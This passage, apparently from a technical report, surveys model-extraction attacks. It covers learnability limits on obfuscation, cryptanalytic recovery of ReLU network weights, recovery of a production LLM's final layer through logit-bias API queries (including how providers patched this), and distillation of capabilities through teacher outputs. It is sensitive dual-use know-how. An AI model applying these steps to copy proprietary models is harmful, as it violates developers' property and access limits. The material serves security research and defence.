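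The same idea extends to models that separate "yes" from "no" with a flat boundary in d dimensions. Chandrasekaran and colleagues adapted an algorithm that needs about 2d·log(1/ε) queries to find the direction of the boundary to within ε. Improving the accuracy from one part in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of queries. They could extract most such models with about 900 queries, which cost $0.09 at Amazon's price of $0.0001 per prediction. When the service randomly altered its answers at a fixed rate, the cost rose to only $3.65.

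An algorithm by Kushilevitz and Mansour can approximately copy a decision tree with n input bits and m nodes using only yes-or-no answers to queries. The copy disagrees with the tree on at most a fraction ε of all inputs, and the number of queries is polynomial in n, m and 1/ε. This is weaker than exact learning, because guaranteeing agreement on all 2ⁿ inputs would require ε smaller than 2⁻ⁿ, and the bound on the number of queries would then grow exponentially with n.

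Finite automata are another well-known learnable class, but the learner needs more than ordinary queries. A finite automaton reads its input one symbol at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. Angluin's algorithm learns any such machine exactly, using both ordinary and equivalence queries. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete automaton, and a teacher either confirms it or supplies an input on which it is wrong. Chandrasekaran and colleagues saw no prediction service that supported equivalence queries.

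Without equivalence queries, exact learning fails even for small automata. For example, an automaton with n + 2 states can check an n-bit password, and ordinary queries reveal the password only to someone who guesses it. In a thesis on obfuscation, Zobernig calls automata evasive if no one can learn them from query access, and constructs an obfuscator for a special class of evasive automata.

An attacker can try to replace an equivalence query with random tests. If a copy is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs, it passes N random tests with probability (1 − ε)^N. A copy that is wrong on one input in a thousand has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 3,000 tests, so passing them is good evidence of a lower error rate. But passing does not show that the copy is right on every input. For example, a copy of the password automaton that rejects everything would almost certainly pass.

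### A copy that is almost always right

A function is approximately learnable if an efficient algorithm can output a program that agrees with the function on most inputs from a given distribution. A 128-bit password check is trivially learnable in this sense. The learner makes no queries and outputs a program that always returns 0 (reject), which is wrong on a uniformly random input with probability 2⁻¹²⁸.

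The copy is nearly perfect by this measure, but it contains no information about the password. An obfuscator can therefore still have something to protect when a function is approximately learnable. In later work on functions that almost always output 0, Barak et al. propose a goal called input hiding. Given the obfuscated program, it should be hard to find any input on which the output is 1.

The trivial obfuscator, which publishes the learner's program, also fails here because that program rejects every password, including the correct one. The theorem about publishing L^C and its corollary for indistinguishability obfuscation both apply only when L^C agrees with C on every input.

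An approximation's accuracy depends on the inputs used to measure it. A program that always outputs 0 approximates a password checker well on random strings, but it would be wrong on most real logins, because people mostly type the correct password. Similarly, a copy of a language model could match the original on almost every prompt that customers send and still differ completely on strings of random tokens.

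### When secure obfuscation implies learnability

Approximate learning also limits what obfuscators can do, although the limit depends heavily on how one defines security. Hofheinz and colleagues propose a definition in which the simulator has to produce a whole fake obfuscation. The developer draws a function f at random from a class. A distinguisher D then receives either a real obfuscation O(f) or a fake one that the simulator S made by querying f, and tries to tell which it has. The definition requires that for every efficient D there is an efficient S such that

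|Pr[D^f(O(f)) = 1] − Pr[D^f(S^f) = 1]| ≤ neg(k)

where k measures the length of the secret that determines f. D can also query f. Otherwise the simulator could pick some other function from the class and obfuscate that, and D would have no way to notice.

Hada and Wee had already connected definitions of this kind with learning. Hofheinz and colleagues show that under their definition, every class of deterministic functions that has a secure obfuscator must be approximately learnable. The distinguisher D can pick a random input x, run the program it receives, and compare the output with f(x). A real obfuscation always passes this test, so the simulator's program must pass it almost always. The simulator must therefore be able to query f and output a program that agrees with f on all but a negligible fraction of inputs, which makes it an approximate learner. The same argument works if D draws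 x from any other distribution it can sample efficiently, such as realistic prompts, although the simulator may differ.

The result rules out secure obfuscation, in this sense, for some natural functions, including all pseudorandom functions. A pseudorandom function has a secret key, and its answers look random to anyone without the key. A simulator can query only a tiny share of the 2ᵏ inputs, and those answers don't help it predict the rest, so its fake program would fail at a random x.

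This argument fails under the one-bit virtual black-box definition. An attacker can run the obfuscated program at a random x and output one bit of the answer, but the simulator can imitate that by querying f at a random x. It doesn't have to produce a whole program before the test begins. Barak and colleagues constructed pseudorandom functions that no one can obfuscate even in the one-bit sense, but they contrived these functions for that purpose. Other functions that are hard to learn might still have a one-bit virtual black-box obfuscation.

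Averaging over a random f also matters. Wee's definition requires security for every function in the class, which is partly why it also requires exact learning. Under the average-case definition, password checks have a very simple obfuscation. The developer publishes Π(p), where p is a random password and Π is a one-way permutation, a one-to-one scrambling that is easy to compute but hard to undo. The program checks guesses against Π(p), as the earlier construction did with R(p). The simulator publishes Π(p′) for its own random p′, and D can't distinguish the two unless it finds p.

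A construction can satisfy the average-case definition and still leak something that virtual black-box obfuscation would hide. Hofheinz and colleagues note that Π might reveal half the bits of p and still be one-way. A version that publishes the first bit of the password unscrambled would meet their definition but not the one-bit definition, because an attacker could read that bit.

The learnability result also covers only deterministic functions. If f gives random outputs, D can't check a program by comparing its answers with f's, because even two runs of f would differ. This exception is useful in cryptography, where secure encryption has to be random. Hohenberger and colleagues used it to obfuscate a program that converts a message encrypted for one person into a message encrypted for another.

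Language models also produce random outputs when they sample text, but the exception probably helps little with them. Encryptions of different messages look alike to someone without the key, whereas a model's answers can be told apart, so D could ask a yes-or-no question a hundred times and compare how often each program outputs "yes". The exception also requires that D can neither see nor choose the random numbers that f uses, and someone with a local copy of a model might be able to do both.

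### Which kind of learning could apply to a large network

No efficient algorithm can exactly learn every neural network that takes bits as input, because even one neuron can act as a password check. Consider

f(x) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1)

If each of the three inputs is 0 or 1, this network outputs 1 for 101 and 0 for the other seven combinations. The same construction works for a password of any length, so an algorithm that could exactly learn all such networks with a feasible number of queries could also find 128-bit passwords.

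The proof depends on restricting inputs to bits. If the interface accepts any number, an attacker can enter 1,000 in one position and 0 in the rest, then repeat this for each position. In the example, the output is 999 when the 1,000 is in the first or third position and 0 when it is in the second, which reveals the password 101. A 128-bit password would take 128 queries. An image classifier may accept finely graded numbers, which an attacker can exploit. A language model's public interface normally accepts only tokens, so this attack isn't available.

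Knowing which questions to ask and working backwards from the answers to a program are bigger obstacles to learning a large model exactly than the amount of information it contains. A model with 100 billion 16-bit weights contains at most 1.6 trillion bits. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 16.6 bits, so a 500-token answer carries at most about 8,300. At that rate, roughly 190 million answers could in principle hold the whole model. But if a model behaves normally except in response to one secret phrase, a learner that never finds the phrase can't learn the model exactly.

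None of this proves that a particular frontier model can't be exactly learned, because training might produce only networks from some easier class. But nobody has shown that it does, and an exact copy would have to match the model on every input it accepts, including meaningless strings of tokens. A developer therefore can't use the trivial-obfuscation theorem to conclude that there is nothing left to protect.

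Approximate learning on ordinary prompts is more realistic, but the cryptographic standard for a copy is far stricter than a thief's. If an attacker's copy gives a noticeably different answer to one prompt in twenty, D will soon tell it from the original, so it doesn't qualify as a simulator's fake. If no efficient learner can do much better than that for a class of deterministic models, the class has no secure obfuscation under the definition of Hofheinz and colleagues. Customers may still find the copy just as useful as the original, so a model can be too hard to learn for that definition and yet lose most of its commercial value to someone who copies it through queries.

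## Recovering parameters from a model's answers

No efficient algorithm can exactly learn every neural network from queries, but researchers have used queries to recover almost all the weights of some trained networks, mostly small image classifiers built from ReLUs. Published attacks on large language models have recovered only the final layer.

### A neuron leaves a kink

A ReLU is made of two straight pieces, so a network that combines ReLUs with linear layers is piecewise linear. Its graph consists of flat pieces that meet at creases, and each crease marks the inputs at which some neuron switches on or off. The crease's direction depends on that neuron's weights, so an attacker who measures the direction learns about the weights.

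Suppose the secret model has a single neuron,

f(x₁, x₂) = 5·ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1) + 4

and the attacker can enter any two numbers and read the exact output. The attacker first keeps x₂ at 0 and varies x₁. The output is 4 at x₁ = −2 and at x₁ = −1, so the function is flat there. It is 29 at x₁ = 2 and 39 at x₁ = 3, which is a slope of 10. The two straight lines meet at x₁ = −0.5, so the kink is at the point (−0.5, 0).

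Next the attacker takes a small step δ from the kink x in both directions and computes the second difference,

f(x + δ) + f(x − δ) − 2f(x)

This is zero on a flat piece, because the rise on one side cancels the fall on the other, but nonzero at the kink, because the neuron contributes on only one side.

- A step of 0.1 in x₁ gives 5 + 4 − 8 = 1.
- A step of 0.1 in x₂ gives 4 + 5.5 − 8 = 1.5.
- A step of 0.1 in both gives 4 + 4.5 − 8 = 0.5.

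The first two results show that the weight on x₂ is 1.5 times as large as the weight on x₁. If the two weights had the same sign, their effects would add up to 2.5 in the third test. The result is 0.5, so the signs are opposite. The neuron's input must be zero at (−0.5, 0), which makes it a multiple of x₁ − 1.5x₂ + 0.5. Since the function rises to the right of the kink with slope 10, the attacker can write

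f(x₁, x₂) = 10·ReLU(x₁ − 1.5x₂ + 0.5) + 4

This is the original function with the neuron rescaled, so the attacker has an equally good model.

The last step is harder when there are other neurons. For any number u, ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) = u. A neuron that switches on to the right of a kink therefore differs from one that switches on to the left only by a linear term, and other neurons could supply that term. The second differences are the same in both cases. This creates the sign problem, in which the attacker knows where each neuron's crease lies but not on which side the neuron is active.

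### Working through the layers

Jagielski and colleagues built the first practical attack of this kind that needed only inputs and outputs, for networks with one hidden layer. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020), Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov extended the method to deeper networks. They compared a network to a block cipher, which also alternates secret linear steps with public non-linear ones, and borrowed techniques that cryptographers use to find a cipher's key. Their attacker sees only the model's outputs. They say this setting covers published obfuscated models as well as online services.

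The attack starts by searching along random lines for kinks. In a deep network, a kink may come from a neuron in any layer, and the attacker can't tell at first which layer. So the attacker calculates the weight ratios for every kink as if it came from the first layer, then keeps the ratios that recur. Kinks from the same first-layer neuron give the same ratios, while kinks from deeper neurons mostly give results that don't match one another, because the earlier layers bend those neurons' creases.

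Once the attacker also knows the signs, they can compute the first layer's output for any input. They can then treat the remaining layers as a smaller network that takes those outputs as its inputs, and repeat the process on its first layer. The final layer has no ReLU after it, so the attacker can recover it by solving a set of linear equations.

Layers after the first are harder to recover. For a typical input, about half the neurons in a layer are off, and a neuron that is off reveals nothing about the weights leading out of it. The attacker must therefore recover parts of a neuron's weights from several kinks and join them where they overlap. Errors also grow from layer to layer. Carlini and his co-authors found that an error of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer grew to 10⁻⁴ in the second, which made recovery of the third fail. To fix this, they used the rough weights to predict where more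 kinks should be, found the exact positions of those kinks, and corrected the weights.

The signs are easy to find if no layer is wider than the one before it. The attacker starts at a kink, where a neuron's input is zero, and looks for two model inputs, one that raises only this neuron's input above zero and one that lowers only it below zero. Lowering the neuron's input doesn't change the output, because the neuron stays off. So if the output changes when the attacker expects the neuron's input to fall, the guessed sign is wrong.

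Most useful networks have some layers that are wider than their inputs, so the attacker can't change one neuron's value in those layers without changing others. For these layers, the 2020 attack tried every combination of the neurons' signs. A layer of ten neurons has 1,024 combinations, but a layer of 256 has 2²⁵⁶, which is far too many to try.

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab et al., 2023) replaced this search with a method called the neuron wiggle. The attacker chooses a small change to the input that affects the target neuron much more than the others, then applies it in both directions. The output usually changes more on the side where the neuron is active. A single comparison can be wrong, so the attacker repeats it at many kinks and takes the majority result. About 200 kinks per neuron were enough in most layers of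 the paper's test network.

### Results from 2020 to 2026

That test network had eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million parameters. But the experiment recovered only the signs, with everything else about the weights already known. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the existing method for recovering the rest didn't work in the deeper layers, and that complete attacks had rarely got past the third hidden layer.

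They found two reasons for this. In deep layers, the equations often had too little information to determine the weights, and kinks from still deeper neurons could be mistaken for kinks from the target layer. After fixing both problems, they ran a complete attack on networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons each. On one trained to recognise objects in CIFAR-10 images, they recovered 99.9 per cent of the weights that could affect the output. But the missing 0.1 per cent mattered for about 27 per cent of inputs, because a single weight can be in use for a large share of them. With sixteen neurons per layer, the attack stopped at the seventh layer.

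*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement that the attacker know the number and width of the layers. The attack guesses that a layer has one neuron, then two, and so on, and checks each guess with the sign test described above. If the guess is too low, the attacker can't control the neurons it leaves out, and neither of the two test inputs gives the same output as the kink. At the correct width, one of them does. The attack recovered the architecture of every network it was tested on.

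The table compares complete attacks on networks whose numerical outputs the attacker could see.

| Attack | Hidden layers | Parameters | Queries | Time | Error of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | 1 of 128 neurons | 100,480 | 1.2 million | not reported in the comparison | up to about 34 |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | 1 of 128 neurons | 100,480 | 3.0 million | under an hour | up to 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
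| Liu and colleagues | 8 of 8 neurons | about 25,000 | about 930 million | 19.5 hours | under 0.04 per cent on 74 per cent of inputs |
| Shen and colleagues | 2 of 64 neurons | about 55,000 | 8.4 million | 44 minutes | up to 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ |

The figures for the first two rows come from the 2020 comparison, which reports the worst error found over a wide range of inputs. Depth has increased the number of queries needed much more than size has. The eight-layer network had the fewest parameters in the table but took over a hundred times as many queries as any other.

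Attackers can also work from labels alone. An image classifier that returns only "dog" or "car" doesn't reveal its kinks directly, because a small change to the input usually leaves the label unchanged. But the boundary between "dog" and "car" is made of flat pieces, and it bends where it crosses a neuron's crease. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that follows the boundary until it bends and uses the bends in place of kinks. The best earlier attack of this type worked on networks of at most four neurons. The 2024 attack recovered 935,370 parameters, most to at least 18 bits of precision, from a CIFAR-10 classifier with four hidden layers.

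That result was a proof of concept. The reported times on a 256-core machine were about 16 hours for the weights up to sign and 8.5 hours for the signs. They exclude sorting the bends by neuron, which would have taken weeks. The experiment also assumed at each layer that the earlier ones had been recovered perfectly, and it calculated some slopes from the model itself instead of measuring them with queries.

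*Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) disputes the claim that the method always runs in polynomial time. A neuron that is almost always on leaves hardly any bends, and one such neuron can stop the attack. Seeing it switch off becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. However, *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) reports speeding up the sorting step by several orders of magnitude. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) presents a label-only attack that runs from start to finish.

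### What the attacks need

The attacker must be able to enter any number, and the model must compute very precisely. Most attacks assume 64-bit arithmetic. In the one-neuron example, a step of 10⁻⁶ instead of 0.1 would produce second differences of about 10⁻⁵. A standard 16-bit format can't represent any number between 4 and about 4.004, so rounding would erase the differences. Larger steps would give larger differences, but in a big network those steps would cross other creases. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) says the polynomial-time attacks don't apply to the larger 16-bit convolutional networks it studies.

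The type of network matters too, though less than it used to. The 2020 attack required fully connected layers and ReLUs. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes later work on other activation functions and shows how to recover both the architecture and the parameters of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across an image. The positions of the zeros in the recovered weights show the filter's size and how far it moves at each step.

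Even a successful attack determines the weights only up to the reordering and rescaling described earlier. Matching the model's predictions doesn't establish even that much. *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) combines weight recovery with training on the model's labels, and explains why a copy that agrees with the original's predictions may still have different parameters. The paper's weight recovery also used information that a customer wouldn't have, including the model's hidden activations.

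Jagielski and colleagues prove that some two-layer ReLU networks with 3k neurons take about pᵏ queries to extract, where p is the number of values each input can have. These networks output zero except in one tiny region, like the password checks described earlier. With 8-bit pixels, p is 256, so a network of 48 neurons could require 256¹⁶ = 2¹²⁸ queries. The successful attacks depend on trained networks not outputting zero almost everywhere.

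### The last layer of a language model

A language model's final layer is easier to recover than the rest, and the method doesn't depend on ReLUs. The model turns a prompt x into a list of d numbers, the hidden vector h(x), where d is the model's hidden width. The final layer multiplies it by a matrix W to get the logits:

z = W·h(x)

If the vocabulary has V tokens and the hidden width is d, then W has V rows and d columns. V is typically much larger than d. A model might have 100,000 tokens and a hidden width of 4,096, so each answer contains 100,000 logits, but only 4,096 of them can vary independently. All possible logit vectors therefore lie in a d-dimensional subspace of a V-dimensional space.

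For example, if a model has a vocabulary of three tokens and a hidden width of two, and the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the third logit is always the sum of the first two. Three prompts might give the logit vectors (2, 1, 3), (0, 4, 4) and (5, −1, 4). An attacker who has never seen W can notice that the third vector is 2.5 times the first minus 0.875 times the second, so there are only two independent directions and the hidden width is two.

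For a real model, the attacker collects the logits for n prompts and places them side by side in a matrix Z. If H contains the corresponding hidden vectors, then

Z = W·H

The rank of Z, which is the number of independent directions among its columns, can't exceed d. With more than d varied prompts, it normally equals d. Rounding adds small errors, but the attacker can still estimate d by computing the singular values of Z, which measure how much it varies in each direction, and counting those that come before the sudden drop.

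The same calculation gives the final layer up to an invertible matrix. For any invertible d × d matrix S,

W·H = (W·S)·(S⁻¹·H)

so the answers can't distinguish W from W·S. In the model with 100,000 tokens, W contains about 410 million numbers, and S accounts for about 17 million of them. The attacker therefore learns most of what there is to know about W, but W may be a tiny part of the model. With 131,072 tokens and a hidden width of 16,384, it would hold about 2.1 billion parameters, or 0.2 per cent of a model with a trillion.

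Commercial interfaces didn't return all the logits, but some returned enough to reconstruct them. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, did this using the option to add a bias to chosen tokens. Suppose an interface returns log probabilities for the five most likely tokens. The attacker adds the same large bias to five tokens, which pushes them into the top five, and calculates the differences between their logits. The attacker can cover the whole vocabulary by keeping one token the same in every request and changing the other four.

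Carlini et al. (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, extracted the whole final layer of two OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20, and found hidden widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the exact width of gpt-3.5-turbo, which they didn't publish, and estimated that extracting its final layer would cost less than $2,000. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, spent under $1,000 to independently estimate that model's width at about 4,096.

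Finlayson and his co-authors describe other uses for the subspace. An attacker who knows it can calculate all the logits for a new prompt from about d of them, so getting full outputs takes far fewer queries. The subspace also identifies the model, because two separately trained models almost certainly have different ones. A customer could use this to check whether a provider has changed a model without saying so.

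OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response to the attack by Carlini, Paleka and colleagues. The faster version of the attack needs log probabilities that include the effect of the logit bias, so a provider can stop it by refusing requests that use both options or by reporting the probabilities from before the bias was added. A slower version works on interfaces that return only the chosen token. The attacker raises one token's bias until that token overtakes the most likely one, and the bias needed gives the difference between their logits. To stop this version too, a provider has to limit the bias option itself.

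### Low rank beyond the last layer

The final layer limits the rank of the logits only for the next token. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, studied the logits as the text continues. These logits form a table with a row for every prompt h and a column for every pair of a continuation f and a possible next token a. Each entry is the logit of a after the model reads h followed by f. If the continuations are empty, the rank is at most d, as before. With longer continuations, the model processes the new text through all its layers, and nothing in the architecture obviously keeps the rank low.

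They tested a range of language models and found that tables of this kind were close to low-rank, meaning that one prompt's row is nearly a weighted sum of other prompts' rows. They used this to generate a reply to a target prompt by combining a model's outputs on unrelated prompts, some of them nonsensical.

If the table had a rank of exactly r, the whole model would reduce to a simple machine. Choose r columns from which all the others can be calculated, and let s(h) be the entries of row h in those columns. Adding a token b to the prompt gives the row for hb. Its entry for the continuation f is the same as the entry in row h for the continuation bf, since the model reads the same text either way. That entry is a fixed combination of the r chosen ones, so

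s(hb) = M_b·s(h)

for some r × r matrix M_b that depends only on the token b. One matrix per token, a starting vector and a rule for reading off the next logits would reproduce every answer.

In a second paper, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), Golowich, Liu and Shetty prove that an efficient algorithm can use queries to learn any model with approximately low logit rank. The algorithm needs logits for texts it chooses. Ordinary samples of text wouldn't be enough, because a low-rank model can encode noisy parities. In a noisy parity problem, each example is labeled by whether a secret subset of its bits contains an odd number of ones, but some labels are wrong. Cryptographers believe that finding the subset from random examples is hard.

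This is the closest theoretical result to a proof that language models can be learned from queries, but it guarantees only an approximate copy. A low-rank model can still hide a password. The automaton described earlier needs only 130 states to check a 128-bit password. If a model's answers depend only on that automaton's state, the model's table has at most 130 different rows, so its rank is at most 130.

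"Efficient" also means polynomial, which may still require a very large amount of computation. With a rank of 1,000 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the matrices M_b would together contain 10¹¹ numbers unless they had further structure. How well the theorem applies to real models depends on how closely they fit the low-rank description, and Golowich, Liu and Shetty have not used it to extract a commercial model.

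### How many answers an exact copy needs

Counting bits, as in the earlier estimate for a smaller model, gives a minimum number of answers for any method. Suppose a model has 10¹² parameters of 8 bits each, and that to the attacker every setting of those bits is equally likely. With a vocabulary of 2¹⁷ tokens, an answer of 1,000 tokens carries at most 17,000 bits. After q answers, the attacker can have seen at most 2^(17,000q) different sets of replies, and so can tell apart at most that many models. Recovering the weights exactly therefore takes at least

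8 × 10¹² / 17,000 ≈ 4.7 × 10⁸

answers. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, 470 million answers would cost $4.7 million.

Real text carries far less than 17 bits per token, because most of it is predictable. Some of the rest comes from random sampling and reveals nothing about the weights. The useful information in an answer is the attacker's uncertainty about it beforehand, minus the uncertainty that someone who knew the weights would still have. For illustration, suppose the attacker already has a similar model and is uncertain by 1 bit per token, of which 0.9 bits are due to sampling. Each answer then supplies 100 useful bits, and the attacker needs 8 × 10¹⁰ answers, which cost $800 million. An attacker could learn more from each answer by choosing strange prompts or switching off random sampling where the interface allows it.

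The bound is much weaker if the interface returns full logits. With a hidden width of 16,384 and 16 bits for each independent number, each position in the text could supply roughly 260,000 bits, so about 30,000 answers of 1,000 tokens would be enough in principle. With that many answers, the limit on bits no longer protects the weights, but the attacker still has to find a way to compute them.

The bound is also weaker if the weights are compressible, because the attacker needs to recover only a shorter file that produces exactly the same function. At 2 bits per parameter instead of 8, the minimum falls to about 1.2 × 10⁸ answers. The attacker also doesn't need to recover the order of the neurons within a layer, but this saves little. For a layer of 1,000 neurons with 1,000 inputs each, it saves about 8,500 bits out of 8 million. Knowledge of the training process could save far more. In the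 extreme case, someone with the developer's code, data and random seeds could repeat the training and get the weights without querying the model.

### No full transformer yet

Current language models are transformers, and no published method recovers all the weights of a transformer of useful size from its answers. The methods for ReLU networks don't carry over easily. A transformer's attention layers multiply hidden values by one another, so the function isn't piecewise linear and its neurons don't leave the simple kinks those methods look for. The models also often run at 16 bits or less, which makes small changes in output harder to measure. Users enter discrete tokens, so they can't make the small input changes the methods rely on.

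The developer of an obfuscated copy can preserve this last obstacle by making the copy accept only tokens. If it also accepted the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, whoever has the copy could make small changes to those numbers, which a hosted model's customers normally can't do.

These obstacles protect the exact weights, but an attacker who only wants a model that does the same work can train a substitute on the original's answers.

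## How distillation copies a capability

In distillation, the student has its own weights and often a different architecture from the teacher's, and it only has to perform the teacher's tasks well enough. The most common form uses only text, and the attacker doesn't need to make small changes to the input or see high-precision outputs.

### From prompts to a trained student

The attacker starts with prompts that call for the wanted capability, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks, sends them to the teacher, saves the replies, and discards any that are wrong or unreadable. This filtering is easy if the problems have known answers or the programs come with tests, because a script can check the replies.

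The next step is supervised fine-tuning. The attacker takes a model already trained on general text and trains it further on the saved examples, which makes it more likely to write what the teacher wrote. Many developers then continue with reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts problems itself and training makes successful attempts more likely.

The Chinese company DeepSeek used the first part of this recipe in January 2025. According to TheSequence's *The Trace Is the Teacher* (2026), DeepSeek had its reasoning model R1 write about 800,000 worked solutions, including false starts and self-corrections, and filtered them for correctness and readability. It then fine-tuned existing Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, on the remaining solutions. It used no reinforcement learning on the fine-tuned models.

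OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* points out that one model can also learn from another's judgments about which answers are better and why. For example, the student might write four answers to a question. The attacker could then ask the teacher to rank them and train the student to prefer the top-ranked one. Because the ranking is text, the attacker can get it through an ordinary chat interface.

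### Matching probabilities and matching text

During fine-tuning, the student reads a text that the teacher wrote and predicts each token from the ones before it. If q(a) is the probability that the student gives to token a, and the teacher's next token was x, the loss at that position is

L_text = −log q(x)

The loss is small if the student considered x likely. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over all positions.

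An older method, which goes back to a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, trains the student to match the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary, including those the teacher didn't choose. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, write a loss of this kind, which in simpler notation is

L_full = −τ² Σ p_τ(a) · log q_τ(a)

The sum runs over all tokens a. The teacher's probabilities p_τ and the student's q_τ are the softmax of their logits divided by a temperature τ. At τ = 1 these are the ordinary probabilities. A higher temperature makes them more even, so unlikely tokens count for more. The factor τ² keeps the training steps about the same size as τ changes.

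Suppose the teacher gives three possible next tokens the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At τ = 1, with natural logarithms, L_full is 0.887. A student that matched the teacher perfectly would reach the minimum, 0.802.

With sampled text, the loss depends on which token the teacher wrote. The loss is 0.693 if the teacher wrote the first token, 1.204 if it wrote the second and 1.609 if it wrote the third. Weighted by how often the teacher writes each token, these losses again average 0.887. *On-Policy Distillation* (Lu, 2025), an article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, says more generally that sampled sequences give an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution and lead to the same objective. So an interface that returns only text makes the training signal noisier, but it doesn't change what the student learns to match.

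The attacker needs the teacher's full logits or probabilities at every position to compute L_full. Open weights provide these, but commercial interfaces don't. The Interconnects newsletter article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says the technical form of distillation is therefore impossible through such interfaces, and describes current practice as training on synthetic data. An obfuscated copy that output full logits would make the technical form possible again.

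Full probabilities may not carry much more information than text, even though they show how the teacher rates the tokens it rejected, which researchers call "dark knowledge". In the example, raising τ to 2 would give the two less likely tokens more influence by changing the teacher's probabilities to about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. But Busbridge and colleagues got their best students at τ = 1, where the target is exactly the distribution that ordinary sampling draws from. Text also works when the two models have different vocabularies, because the student can split it into tokens in its own way, whereas L_full requires the vocabularies to match.

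### Marking the student's own attempts

A student that learns only from the teacher's texts never practises recovering from its own mistakes. Lu compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into. After one early error, the student is in a situation its training data didn't cover, so it is more likely to make another.

These errors matter most in long answers. If the student has a 0.1 per cent chance of going off course at each token, it has a 37 per cent chance of staying on course for 1,000 tokens and about a 0.005 per cent chance for 10,000.

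In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher scores every token of it. ("Policy" is the term in reinforcement learning for the system that chooses what to do, which here is the student.) A simple score for a token x is

score(x) = log p(x) − log q(x)

where p and q are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to x after reading everything the student has written so far. Suppose the student writes a plus sign where the solution needs a multiplication sign. If it gave the plus sign a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.001, the score is −6.2. Where both models give the next token a probability of 0.9, the score is zero. The student thus learns where it went wrong, as well as that it did. Maximising the average score is the same as minimising the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the student's distribution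 is from the teacher's.

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the student far less feedback. If the reward is only "right" or "wrong", it provides at most one bit of information about a 5,000-token attempt and doesn't identify which step caused a failure. On-policy distillation would give 5,000 scores for the same attempt, one for each token.

This can save a lot of computing. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) cites a report on the Qwen3 models, whose developers used a large teacher to train small students. They reported that this took roughly a tenth of the GPU hours that reinforcement learning needed and gave better results. NVIDIA used more than ten specialised teachers for its Nemotron 3 Ultra model. Both developers could run the teachers themselves and read whatever probabilities they needed.

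An outsider with a text-only interface can't compute these scores, because they require the teacher's probability for each token of the student's answer. Even an interface that returns a few log probabilities would be awkward to use. The attacker would have to make the teacher continue from each point in the student's answer, and the student's next token would have to be among the few returned.

A student can still learn from its own attempts without those probabilities. *Distillation without the dark*, a post by Baseten, which sells AI training services, replicates a method introduced by Ye and colleagues at Microsoft Research. A second model, the discriminator, learns to tell the teacher's replies from the student's. The student earns a higher reward when the discriminator rates its reply as more like the teacher's, and the discriminator keeps training as the student improves. Baseten used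 the method on eight GPUs to distil GPT-5.2 into a four-billion-parameter student. A text-only interface therefore prevents token-by-token scoring by the teacher, but not every form of on-policy distillation. The discriminator is an imperfect substitute for that scoring, because it learns what the teacher's replies look like and can reward a wrong reply that resembles them.

### What a better teacher is worth

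Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, measured how a student's performance depends on the teacher, the student's size and the amount of training data. They trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students started from scratch and learned only from the teachers' full probabilities. The researchers scored each model by its cross-entropy, the average of −log q(x) on real text the model hadn't seen, so lower is better.

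They fitted a formula that predicts the student's loss L_S to within about 1 per cent:

L_S = L_T + g(L_T) · (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

L_T is the teacher's loss, N is the number of parameters in the student, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The letters A, B, α, β and γ stand for positive constants. The second term is the gap between student and teacher, which shrinks as N and D grow. The factor g, which also depends on how well the student would have done without a teacher, grows as the teacher gets better. (Some students in the experiments did better than their teachers. The formula rules this out, since the gap is always positive, so it is only an approximation.)

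The teacher's size and training data affect the student's performance only through the teacher's loss, L_T. Two teachers with the same loss should produce equally good students, even if one teacher is much larger.

A better teacher can produce a worse student. Improving the teacher lowers its loss, L_T, but widens the gap between its loss and the student's, because a more capable teacher is harder for a small student to imitate. If L_T falls from 2.4 to 2.2 but the gap grows from 0.2 to 0.5, the student's loss rises from 2.6 to 2.7. Researchers call this effect the capacity gap. A thief with a small student might therefore do better by copying a weaker teacher than by copying the best model on the market.

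The study also found that ordinary training on real text always catches up with distillation if the student has enough data and computing power. Distillation gets a student to a given level sooner but doesn't raise the level it could eventually reach. It isn't worth doing for someone who wants only one student and must also pay to train the teacher, but a thief uses a teacher that the developer has already paid for.

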